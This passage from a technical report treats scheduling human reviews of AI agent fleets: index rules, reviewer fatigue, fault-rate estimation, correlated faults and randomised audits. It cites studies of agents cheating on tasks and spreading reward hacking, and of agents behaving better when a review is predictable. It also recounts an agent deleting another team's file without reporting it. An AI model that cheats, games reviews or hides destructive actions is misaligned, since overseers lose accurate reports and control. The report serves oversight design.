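With these less reliable reviews, a 31st daily review would save $65.20 instead of $52.30, because more old faults are left to find. The organisation could also ask for slower, more thorough reviews. Twenty perfect reviews a day would give a loss of $1,810, slightly worse than 30 reviews that find 80% of faults. Twenty-five perfect reviews would reduce the loss to $1,403. In this fleet, more thorough reviews are worthwhile if they take less than about 45% longer.

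The detection rate may also change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier AI systems are weakening. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that the detection rate it measured on one model will hold for the next.

Counting the faults that reviewers find is a poor way to notice such a decline. If the detection rate in the fleet of 100 agents fell from 80% to 50%, the loss would rise by 81%, to $3,177 a day, but the number of faults found would fall only from 8.2 to 6.8 a day, because reviewers would catch most missed faults at a later review. A better test is to give reviewers work that contains known faults. AISI estimated how often its monitor for cheating missed cases by running it on examples that people had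 already identified, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Known examples may be easier to spot than unknown ones, so the true detection rate may be lower than the measured one.

### Reviewers who get tired

More reviewing can make a fleet less safe if it tires the reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a guard that sends some of a coding agent's proposed actions to a person and allows the rest. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%. Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and the 125 test actions were deliberately difficult.

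| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Full escalation does worse because the reviewer uses up attention on harmless actions before reaching some of the dangerous ones. A guard often has to handle actions as they arise, but a daily review schedule can start with the agents that have the highest index. Extra reviews at the end of the day then can't reduce the quality of the earlier ones. This ordering doesn't help with tiredness that lasts until the next day.

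Some evidence suggests that real people tire in this way. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also inserted a dangerous command, disguised as a routine prompt, into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer caught it 89% of the time, regardless of session length. The testers were approving commands while doing their own work, so trained reviewers with time set aside would probably do better. Still, Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer misses nothing looks very optimistic.

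Whittle's relaxation assumes that a review affects other agents only by using up part of a fixed budget. This assumption fails if reviewers' tiredness carries over from one day to the next. If 40 reviews today mean that reviewers find fewer faults tomorrow, each of those reviews also affects every agent due for review tomorrow. Tiredness then becomes a state shared by all the agents, and the right Lagrange multiplier for a review changes with it.

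The simplest solution is to set the budget at a workload that reviewers can sustain. The next table uses the same fleet of 100 agents, with invented detection rates that fall as the daily workload rises.

| Reviews per day | Faults found per faulty agent reviewed | Fleet's loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | $1,810 |
| 25 | 95% | $1,555 |
| 30 | 80% | $1,757 |
| 50 | 50% | $2,017 |

The best budget here is 25, even though the reviewers could get through twice as many. A fixed limit gives up some flexibility, since a team might be able to work harder on one bad day and rest afterwards. Using that flexibility would require a joint model of the agents and the reviewers, probably solved by simulation.

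If reviewers tire at different rates, the organisation also has to decide who does which review. *Sustainable Multi-Agent Crowdsourcing via Physics-Informed Bandits* (Banerjee, 2026) models workers as restless processes whose fatigue rises with work and falls with rest. Past a burnout threshold, a worker's chance of success drops to a tenth of its normal level. In simulations of 200 tasks, rules that kept choosing the apparently best workers caused 23 to 29 burnouts. For a review team, this is an argument against sending every difficult case to the same expert.

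### Guaranteeing every agent a review

An organisation may want to promise that no agent goes more than a certain time without a review, perhaps because it doesn't fully trust its estimates of fault rates. How much this worsens the schedule depends on how much of the review budget the promise uses. For the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents with 100 reviews a day, the effect is as follows.

| Longest wait allowed | Loss per day | Increase |
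|---|---|---|
| no limit | 419 units | none |
| 12 days | 419 units | none |
| 11 days | 424 units | 1.1% |
| 10 days | 450 units | 7.3% |

A 12-day limit changes nothing because the best schedule already meets it. An 11-day limit moves about six reviews a day away from the high-stakes agents. A 10-day limit uses the whole budget and forces the organisation to review every agent equally often. A nine-day limit would need 111 reviews a day, so no schedule could meet it.

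Guaranteeing every agent a review sacrifices more of the benefit when reviews help some agents much more than others. Prins, Mate and colleagues, in *Incorporating Healthcare Motivated Constraints in Restless Bandit Based Resource Allocation*, simulated 500 patients over 180 periods, with 25 calls per period. Under Whittle's rule, about 76% of the patients never received a call. Guaranteeing everyone a call at least once every 60 periods required at least eight of the 25 calls in an average period and preserved 89% of the rule's improvement over making no calls. Guaranteeing a call every 20 periods required all 25 and preserved only 56%.

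Their method is easy to add to an existing schedule. In each period, the scheduler first selects everyone who would otherwise exceed the limit, then fills the remaining slots by index. If too many people reach the limit together, some have to wait until the next period, so guaranteeing that no one exceeds the limit requires planning ahead.

The Chicago Department of Public Health makes a promise of this kind to food businesses. It gives each one a window every year and inspects it exactly once during that window. In *Restless Multi-armed Bandits under Frequency and Window Constraints for Public Service Inspections*, Mao and Perrault (2025) model the window by expanding each business's state to include the month and the number of inspections still allowed, which multiplies the number of states by 14. The index is zero outside the window and rises as the window nears its end.

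This prevents unwanted inspections but can't guarantee a wanted one, because many windows may close in the same month. Mao and Perrault therefore replace the index rule with a plan for the whole year. They choose a month for each inspection using an integer programme, which is a linear programme with whole-number decisions. It maximises the sum of the indices at the chosen times, subject to the monthly budget and the promise to each business. For one inspection per business, standard software can solve it quickly even with thousands of businesses.

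The method was tested on a model of 1,801 Chicago establishments, with failure rates estimated from real inspection records. Choosing the windows well helped more than choosing dates within fixed windows. The total improvement was up to 33%, with the largest gains when the city could inspect some businesses twice a year. Requiring exactly one inspection instead of at most one lowered performance moderately, by about as much as better dates within fixed windows raised it. The city hasn't tested these schedules in practice, so the results depend on the estimated rates.

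Well-chosen windows can also reveal the inspection date. If every window began in the month of the planned inspection, businesses would soon learn when to clean up. Mao and Perrault spread the windows so that an inspection is about equally likely at any point within its window. An organisation that announces review windows to the teams running its agents would need to do the same.

A guarantee can also apply to groups, such as departments or customers. Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, distinguish between guaranteeing each group a share of the service and a minimum rate of success. A department could receive a fifth of all reviews and still have mostly faulty agents if its agents need more attention than the others. Their scheduler keeps a running total of how far each group has fallen behind its target and gives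 higher priority to groups that are further behind. In their simulations this reduced profit, though by less when there was more capacity. An organisation can count reviews directly, but when faults are hidden it would need a reliable estimate of each department's fault rate before it could apply a guarantee based on success.

### Arrivals, departures, long reviews and alerts

An agent's Whittle index depends only on that agent's own model, so after many changes to a fleet the organisation only needs to sort the list again. It needs to compute a new index for an agent when a change alters what a review of that agent would achieve.

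| Change | What the scheduler has to do |
|---|---|
| A new agent of a familiar kind starts work | Look up its index from its initial belief and re-sort |
| An agent stops, or a reviewer is absent | Re-sort, or shorten the day's list |
| An agent has a known end date | Calculate new indices that depend on the days left |
| A fault becomes twice as costly | Double the agent's indices and re-sort |
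| The agent's fault rate changes | Calculate new indices |
| A review takes twice as many hours | Halve the index, rank by value per hour and re-sort |
| A review lasts several days while the agent keeps working | Calculate new indices that depend on the progress made |
| The organisation installs a monitor | Calculate new indices once |
| The monitor raises an alert | Update the belief, look up the new index and re-sort |

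An agent's retirement date can greatly affect the value of reviewing it. The reliable agent in the earlier comparison, with a 2% daily fault rate, has an index of $327 on the 20th day after its last review. If it is due to retire that night, a review that day saves only the day's expected loss, $33. An agent with a constant daily chance of being shut down is easier to handle, because the chance that it will still be running the next day acts as a discount factor, so the discounted version of the index applies.

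The rule for longer reviews comes from a theorem by Biswas and colleagues. If two workers have the same effect on a project but different costs, their indices are inversely proportional to those costs. When reviews are ranked by value per hour, the next one on the list may be too long for the last few hours of the day. A shorter review from further down the list can fill that time.

Reviews that last several days and have a deadline, such as an audit before a software release, resemble the jobs that Sharma and Meshram schedule. Each job has an amount of work left and an amount of time left. If the cost of working is constant, every job with time to spare has the same index. Once a job needs all its remaining time, its index jumps by an amount that reflects the penalty for leaving one more unit of work unfinished. The rule therefore breaks ties at random among reviews with time to spare, even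 if 20 of them are due on the same Friday. A plan like the year-long one for Chicago's inspections, but covering only a few weeks, would avoid a rush before the deadline. Sharma and Meshram's penalty also shrinks as more of a job is finished, although a half-finished audit may be useless.

A monitor changes the indices even on days without alerts, because a fault that would soon trigger an alert is less urgent to look for by hand. Once the organisation has recalculated the indices to allow for this, the scheduler responds to each alert only by updating its belief about the agent and moving the agent to its new place in the list. It can re-sort the list whenever a reviewer becomes free instead of waiting until the next morning. If an alert suggests that the agent is about to do something irreversible, waiting for a free reviewer could still be too slow, so the monitor should suspend the agent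 before the review. A suspended agent still needs a place in the queue, because its work has stopped.

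## When fault rates are unknown, shared or affected by the reviews

The schedules so far assume that the organisation knows each agent's fault rate, that agents go wrong independently, and that the timing of reviews doesn't change how agents behave. All three assumptions may fail for AI agents, and the organisation can often tell from its review records when they do.

### Estimating fault rates and losses

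Fault rates can vary widely between agents, as published tests show. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test run that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

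An organisation can't use these rates as $p$, the daily probability of a new fault. They apply to one run in a scenario that tempts the agent to cheat. A working agent may do many jobs a day, few of which offer that temptation. Suppose an agent with an 8% test rate does 20 jobs a day. If 1% of the jobs resemble the test, the chance of at least one cheat is 1.6% a day. If 10% do, it is 15%. Also, a cheat counts as a fault in the model only if it keeps causing loss, for example because a false result stays in the agent's memory.

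Measured rates also depend on how closely reviewers read the records. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passing runs under ordinary instructions. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The denominators differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

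The organisation's own review records are a better source, but they need careful handling. In the worked schedule for 1,000 agents, reviewers examine routine agents 12 days after their last review and find faults in 72% of them. Dividing 72% by 12 gives a fault rate of 6% a day, which is below the true rate of 10% because the division ignores that an agent that is already faulty can't fail again. The correct estimate is $1-(1-0.72)^{1/12}$.

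One agent's record is usually too short to estimate its fault rate well. A high-stakes agent in that fleet gets about 61 reviews a year, which should find about seven faults if the true daily rate is 2%. By chance, the reviews could easily find two or 12, which would give an estimate of 0.6% or 3.6%. Pooling the records of agents that share a model, tools and type of work gives steadier estimates. The field trial in India similarly pooled data by sorting mothers into 40 clusters.

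The loss $c$ is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on a few bad incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. If those four levels cost \$0, \$100, \$2,000 and \$50,000, severe incidents would make up more than 80% of the total. People are also more likely to post about dramatic incidents and can't report those they never noticed. An organisation would do better to estimate $c$ from its own rework hours, refunds and recovery costs, divided by the number of days each fault lasted.

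### Faults appear only where somebody looks

Review records overrepresent the agents that seemed worth reviewing. In the earlier monitor example, 18% of the 1,000 agents were faulty, compared with 57% of those flagged. An organisation that reviewed only flagged agents might conclude that most of its fleet was faulty. It would also have no review records for the 32 faulty agents that the monitor missed.

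Under the index rule, a wrong estimate can last indefinitely. Suppose an unlucky early record leads the organisation to estimate an ordinary routine agent's fault rate at 30% instead of 10%. The agent would then never get a review, like the unreliable agent in the worked schedule, so no new evidence could correct the estimate.

The remedy is to choose some reviews at random, with known probabilities. Suppose reviewers examine each flagged agent with probability 1/2 and each unflagged agent with probability 1/10. On average they find about 76 faults in the first group and three in the second, and 38% of the agents they examine are faulty. Counting each fault found in the flagged group twice and each one found in the unflagged group ten times gives an average of 183, the true number in the fleet. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 21, mostly because each fault found in the unflagged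 group counts ten times.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, use a more precise version that starts from an automated prediction for every run:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i-m_i)\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is the predicted result of run $i$, $Y_i$ is the true result, $\varphi_i$ is the probability of a human audit, and $R_i$ is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if not. The second term corrects the average error of the predictions, so poor predictions make the estimate noisier but leave it right on average.

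Their paper also explains why measuring a monitor's error rates once isn't enough. It cites an analysis in which three automated judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in short runs but 18% to 48% in the longest. In a partly synthetic test with four agents, applying the same correction to every agent left errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits kept the average error for each agent below 0.3 percentage points.

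Auditors can also concentrate on the groups whose rates are least certain. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) tested a method that learns which tasks need more human labels as it allocates the labelling budget. It matched the accuracy of equal allocation with up to 22.7% fewer labels on synthetic data, but at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey. Because the gain on real data was small, equal random auditing is a reasonable way to start.

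### Learning the rates while scheduling

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy*, combine learning and scheduling in an algorithm called UCWhittle. It divides time into episodes that all start from the same states. In each episode, the scheduler does the following:

1. For every agent, state and action, count how often each next state has followed, and use the proportions as estimates.
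2. Put a confidence interval around each set of estimates, with a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observations.
3. Within these intervals, find the transition probabilities that would give the highest future reward at the current price.
4. Compute Whittle indices from these optimistic probabilities, and choose the $M$ agents with the highest indices in each period.
5. Add the new observations to the counts, and set the next episode's price to the $M$th highest index.

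If an optimistic guess is right, acting on it earns a high reward. If it is wrong, the new observations correct it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with a Whittle policy computed from the true probabilities. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ periods, regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{T\log T}$. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks to zero, roughly halving each time $T$ quadruples. The comparison uses the relaxed problem, so regret doesn't measure the distance from the best schedule under the real budget.

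UCWhittle also requires every agent's state to be visible, including agents that nobody reviews. If faults are hidden, its optimism could leave unfamiliar agents unreviewed. The most favourable guess about such an agent may be that it stays sound without review, which would give it a low index. If the agent's condition were visible, observations would soon correct the mistake, but hidden faults produce no evidence unless someone reviews the agent. A faster variant in the same paper searches for the probabilities that give the highest index. That should direct more reviews to unfamiliar agents, but the regret guarantee doesn't cover this variant.

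The guaranteed intervals are far too wide for rare faults. With 1,000 agents, two states and 95% confidence, an estimate based on 100 observations could be wrong by up to 46 percentage points in the tenth episode. Reducing that to one point would take more than 200,000 observations. In simulations, UCWhittle performed much better than these intervals suggest and generally converged within 600 periods, though with daily reviews 600 periods is more than a year and a half.

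In *Adaptive Scheduling*, Jonah, Yoo and Sthapit (2026) use an algorithm that learns the indices directly from experience, without estimating transition probabilities. This saves modelling work, but a hidden fault produces no visible loss for the algorithm to learn from.

Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, calculate how much data is enough for a near-optimal schedule when all the agents differ. If the scheduler has $n$ samples of every action in every state of every agent, the gap per agent is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of order

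$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The second term comes from the scheduling method, so more data does not shrink it. To reduce the first term to $\varepsilon$, $n$ must grow as $N^2/\varepsilon^2$, so a fleet twice as large needs four times as many samples from each agent. This is demanding, but general methods that treat the fleet as one large process need a number of samples that grows exponentially with $N$.

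The result assumes that agents change independently and that a simulator can produce any state and action on demand. An organisation could test copies of its agents offline, but this would give their fault rates in tests rather than at work. For identical agents that meet some further conditions, Wu and colleagues also prove that small errors in the estimates change the relaxed solution's decisions in at most one state. The cycles in the worked schedule also stayed the same when one fault rate doubled.

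### What a model update undoes

A model update may suddenly change an agent's fault rate, and the old records then come from a system that is no longer running. Even closely related models can differ. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% was close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Confidence intervals designed for continuous monitoring also lose their statistical guarantee when the agent changes. Managers who look at the figures every day need these intervals because they allow for repeated checking. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every run stayed correct throughout in only 53.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for intervals designed for continuous monitoring.

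The old records may still be useful if the organisation gives them less weight. Suppose daily checks of the old version found 40 new faults in 2,000 agent-days, a rate of 2%, and the first 200 agent-days of the new version produce ten, a rate of 5%. Adding the two records together gives 2.3%, which hides the change. Counting the old record as only two faults in 100 agent-days gives 4%. The organisation could collect the new data by moving 20 agents to the new version first and reviewing all of them every day for ten days. During that time, the other agents would not be exposed to any flaw in the update.

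### When many agents fail together

Copies of one model can all fail after the same update or on the same malformed input. Let $F_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ is faulty and 0 if not, with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents. The variance of the faulty share of the fleet is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i\right)&=\frac{1}{N^2}\left[N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]\\
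&=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho\sigma^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The first term disappears as the fleet grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 20% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the expected number of faulty agents is 200, with a standard deviation of about 13. With a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 90, or 9% of the fleet, which is how much the faulty share would vary in a fleet of about 20 independent agents. The large-fleet guarantees no longer apply, because they rely on these swings averaging out.

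Correlation between agents' faults doesn't change the average loss of a fixed schedule if each agent's own fault rate stays the same. The worked schedule still loses 419 units a day on average, with more very good and very bad days. However, 419 is no longer a lower bound, because a schedule that uses one agent's condition to infer the condition of others may do better.

When faults are related, the number found each day varies more. In the worked schedule, reviewers find about 52 faults a day, with a standard deviation of about four if the faults are independent. Days with 30 or 75 findings would suggest a common cause, especially if the extra faults came from one model version.

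When faults can have a shared cause, one review can be informative about many agents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update has a flaw that makes half the agents faulty, and that otherwise 2% are faulty. Before any reviews, each agent has a 6.8% probability of being faulty. If the first review finds a fault, the probability that the update is flawed rises to 74%, and the probability that each other agent is faulty rises to 37%. If the first five reviews find no faults, the probability for each unreviewed agent falls to 2.2%. Separate indices use only an agent's own reviews, so they leave the probability for every unreviewed agent at 6.8% in both cases.

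The scheduler can partly correct this by updating all the beliefs together and looking up the new indices. The indices still don't include the value of what a review may reveal about other agents, so after an update it makes sense to review a few agents of each kind straight away, whatever their rank.

Reviewers also need to repair a shared fault in all affected agents together. Suppose an update makes all 200 high-stakes agents in the worked example faulty one morning. If reviewers repair each agent only when its turn comes in the six-day cycle, the total loss is 5,000 units. But they examine about 33 of these agents on the first day, so they would find the fault that day and could avoid most of the loss by reversing the update for all 200.

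Some shared conditions are visible in advance, such as an outage at a supplier. In *Dynamic Programs with Shared Resources and Signals*, Brown and Zhang (2022) study problems in which a decision maker sees a randomly changing signal that affects every project and then divides a limited resource among the projects. They show that the usual Lagrangian policy is not asymptotically optimal in this setting.

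Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents and 1,000 reviews a day, and a review saves $10 on an agent's ordinary day and $100 on a bad one. Each agent has a bad day one day in ten. If the bad days are independent, about 1,000 agents have one each day, and reviewers can save about $99,000 a day. If all the agents have their bad days together, reviewers save $100,000 on a bad day but only $10,000 on an ordinary one, an average of $19,000 a day. A budget that held only on average would let reviewers hold reviews back for the bad days and save an average of $100,000 a day. This $100,000 bound is far out of reach, however large the fleet. A single price for reviews is also misleading, because a review is worth ten times as much on a bad day as on an ordinary one.

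Brown and Zhang's alternative is a dynamic fluid policy. It tracks the fraction of projects in each state instead of the individual projects, but it keeps the signal random and plans for its possible changes. The policy is asymptotically optimal under mild conditions. The dissertation *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals* also reports this result for applications to capital budgeting and inventory. The theory requires the signal to come from outside, so it doesn't cover faults that agents pass to one another.

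### Faults that spread between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that agents copy cheating from other agents' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents that saw it cheated too, so a repair may have to remove the faulty work from any record that other agents read.

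When faults spread between agents, the index underestimates the value of a review. If each faulty agent makes an average of 0.5 others faulty before somebody corrects it, one fault leads to an average total of $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$ faults, including the original. An index that counts only the reviewed agent's loss then captures about half the benefit. If the average is above 1, the fault can spread through most of the fleet.

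*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to schedule audits for teams of agents that build on one another's work. It represents the work as a graph that links each output to the later outputs that depend on it. An output's weight is the time since its agent's last audit multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. This weight counts again in every later output that inherits the work unchecked. The scheduler chooses the audit that would reduce the total weight most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used the budget.

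For example, take a chain of five outputs whose agents were all last audited one round ago. Auditing the first output would reduce the total by 20, the second by 27, the third by 24, the fourth by 14 and the fifth by 0. The second is the best choice because auditing it covers two outputs and still protects the three that follow.

On a set of coordination tasks, corrupted agents reduced a team's average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and BRA-Audit restored it to 0.82. A method that inspects the agents in every round scored 0.84, but BRA-Audit used 17% fewer tokens. BRA-Audit doesn't use fault rates or losses, so it gives no measure of how far its choices are from the best schedule. But unlike separate indices, it lowers the value of an audit once another audit covers the same work.

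### Why the review order shouldn't be predictable

The index rule is deterministic, so anyone who knows the model can work out when an agent's next review is due. This is harmless if faults are accidents, but if the agents, or the teams that run them, do better work when a review is near, the reviewers will underestimate the fault rate. To detect this, an organisation can compare scheduled reviews with surprise ones that come the same number of days after the last review. If the surprise reviews find clearly more faults, behaviour probably depends on the schedule.

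Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. One side decides when to inspect and the other decides whether to follow the rules. If the inspection dates are known, the other side has a reason to follow the rules only on those dates. If it always follows the rules, inspections are a waste of effort, but without them it has no reason to continue. Neither side therefore has a good fixed plan, and the inspector does better to choose at random. If breaking a rule gains $g$ when nobody inspects and costs $F$ when somebody does, an inspection probability of $q$ deters it when

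$$qF>(1-q)\,g,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q>\frac{g}{g+F}.$$

With a penalty nine times the gain, inspections have to be more than 10% likely.

It is less clear what works as a penalty for an AI agent. In the theoretical model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), an agent that earns a bonus for reported success always reports success unless somebody verifies the result. Warnings alone have mixed effects. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Random audits are useful even if they deter nothing, because they find faults and provide unbiased data.

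A simple mixed schedule fills most of the slots by index and the rest with agents drawn at random from those remaining. The table shows the loss from using this schedule in the fleet of 1,000 agents, assuming that the agents don't react to it.

| Reviews by index | Random reviews | Loss per day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 419 units | none |
| 90 | 10 | 430 units | 2.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 441 units | 5.3% |
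| 0 | 100 | 684 units | 63% |

Ten random reviews add little to the loss because they also find and repair faults, and the index rule then schedules the next reviews of those agents later. Equal rotation loses 450 units. A completely random schedule does much worse because, by chance, more than a quarter of the gaps between reviews are longer than 12 days.

With ten draws a day, an agent that isn't due for review has only a 1.1% chance of being reviewed. By the formula above, that deters rule-breaking only if the penalty is more than 90 times the gain. Giving most of the draws to high-stakes agents would raise their chance to around 6%, but every other agent would still need some chance of review for the estimates to work. Timing also matters less if each review covers everything the agent has done since the last one.

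### Average loss and rare disasters

Minimising average loss can leave a higher risk of disaster than an organisation will accept. In the worked schedule, about ten high-stakes agents are running with a fault on an average day. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per day of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 30%.

The organisation can limit this directly by capping the belief. If it never leaves a high-stakes agent at work when the probability of a fault is above 5%, these agents need a review every three days instead of every six, and the routine agents have to wait 24 days instead of 12. The average loss rises by 27%, from 419 to 533 units a day, while the yearly chance of a disaster falls to about 14%.

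The index rule would produce the same schedule as the 5% cap if a faulty high-stakes agent cost between about 61 and 123 units a day instead of 10. Choosing the cap therefore means valuing the prevention of one disaster at roughly 500,000 units or more. Managers may find that figure easier to discuss than the cap.

A limit on the whole fleet's loss is harder to enforce, because that loss depends on how many agents fail at once and can't be divided into separate one-agent problems. In the earlier example with 200 faulty agents on average, 300 at once would be almost impossible if faults were independent, but quite plausible with a correlation of 0.05. Simulation can estimate the risk, but the simulated agents have to share faults as the real ones do.

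Using more than one model reduces this risk. Dividing those 1,000 agents equally among four unrelated models would reduce the standard deviation of the number of faulty agents from 90 to about 46. But if the additional models go wrong more often than the original, the organisation would accept a higher average loss in exchange for fewer very bad days.
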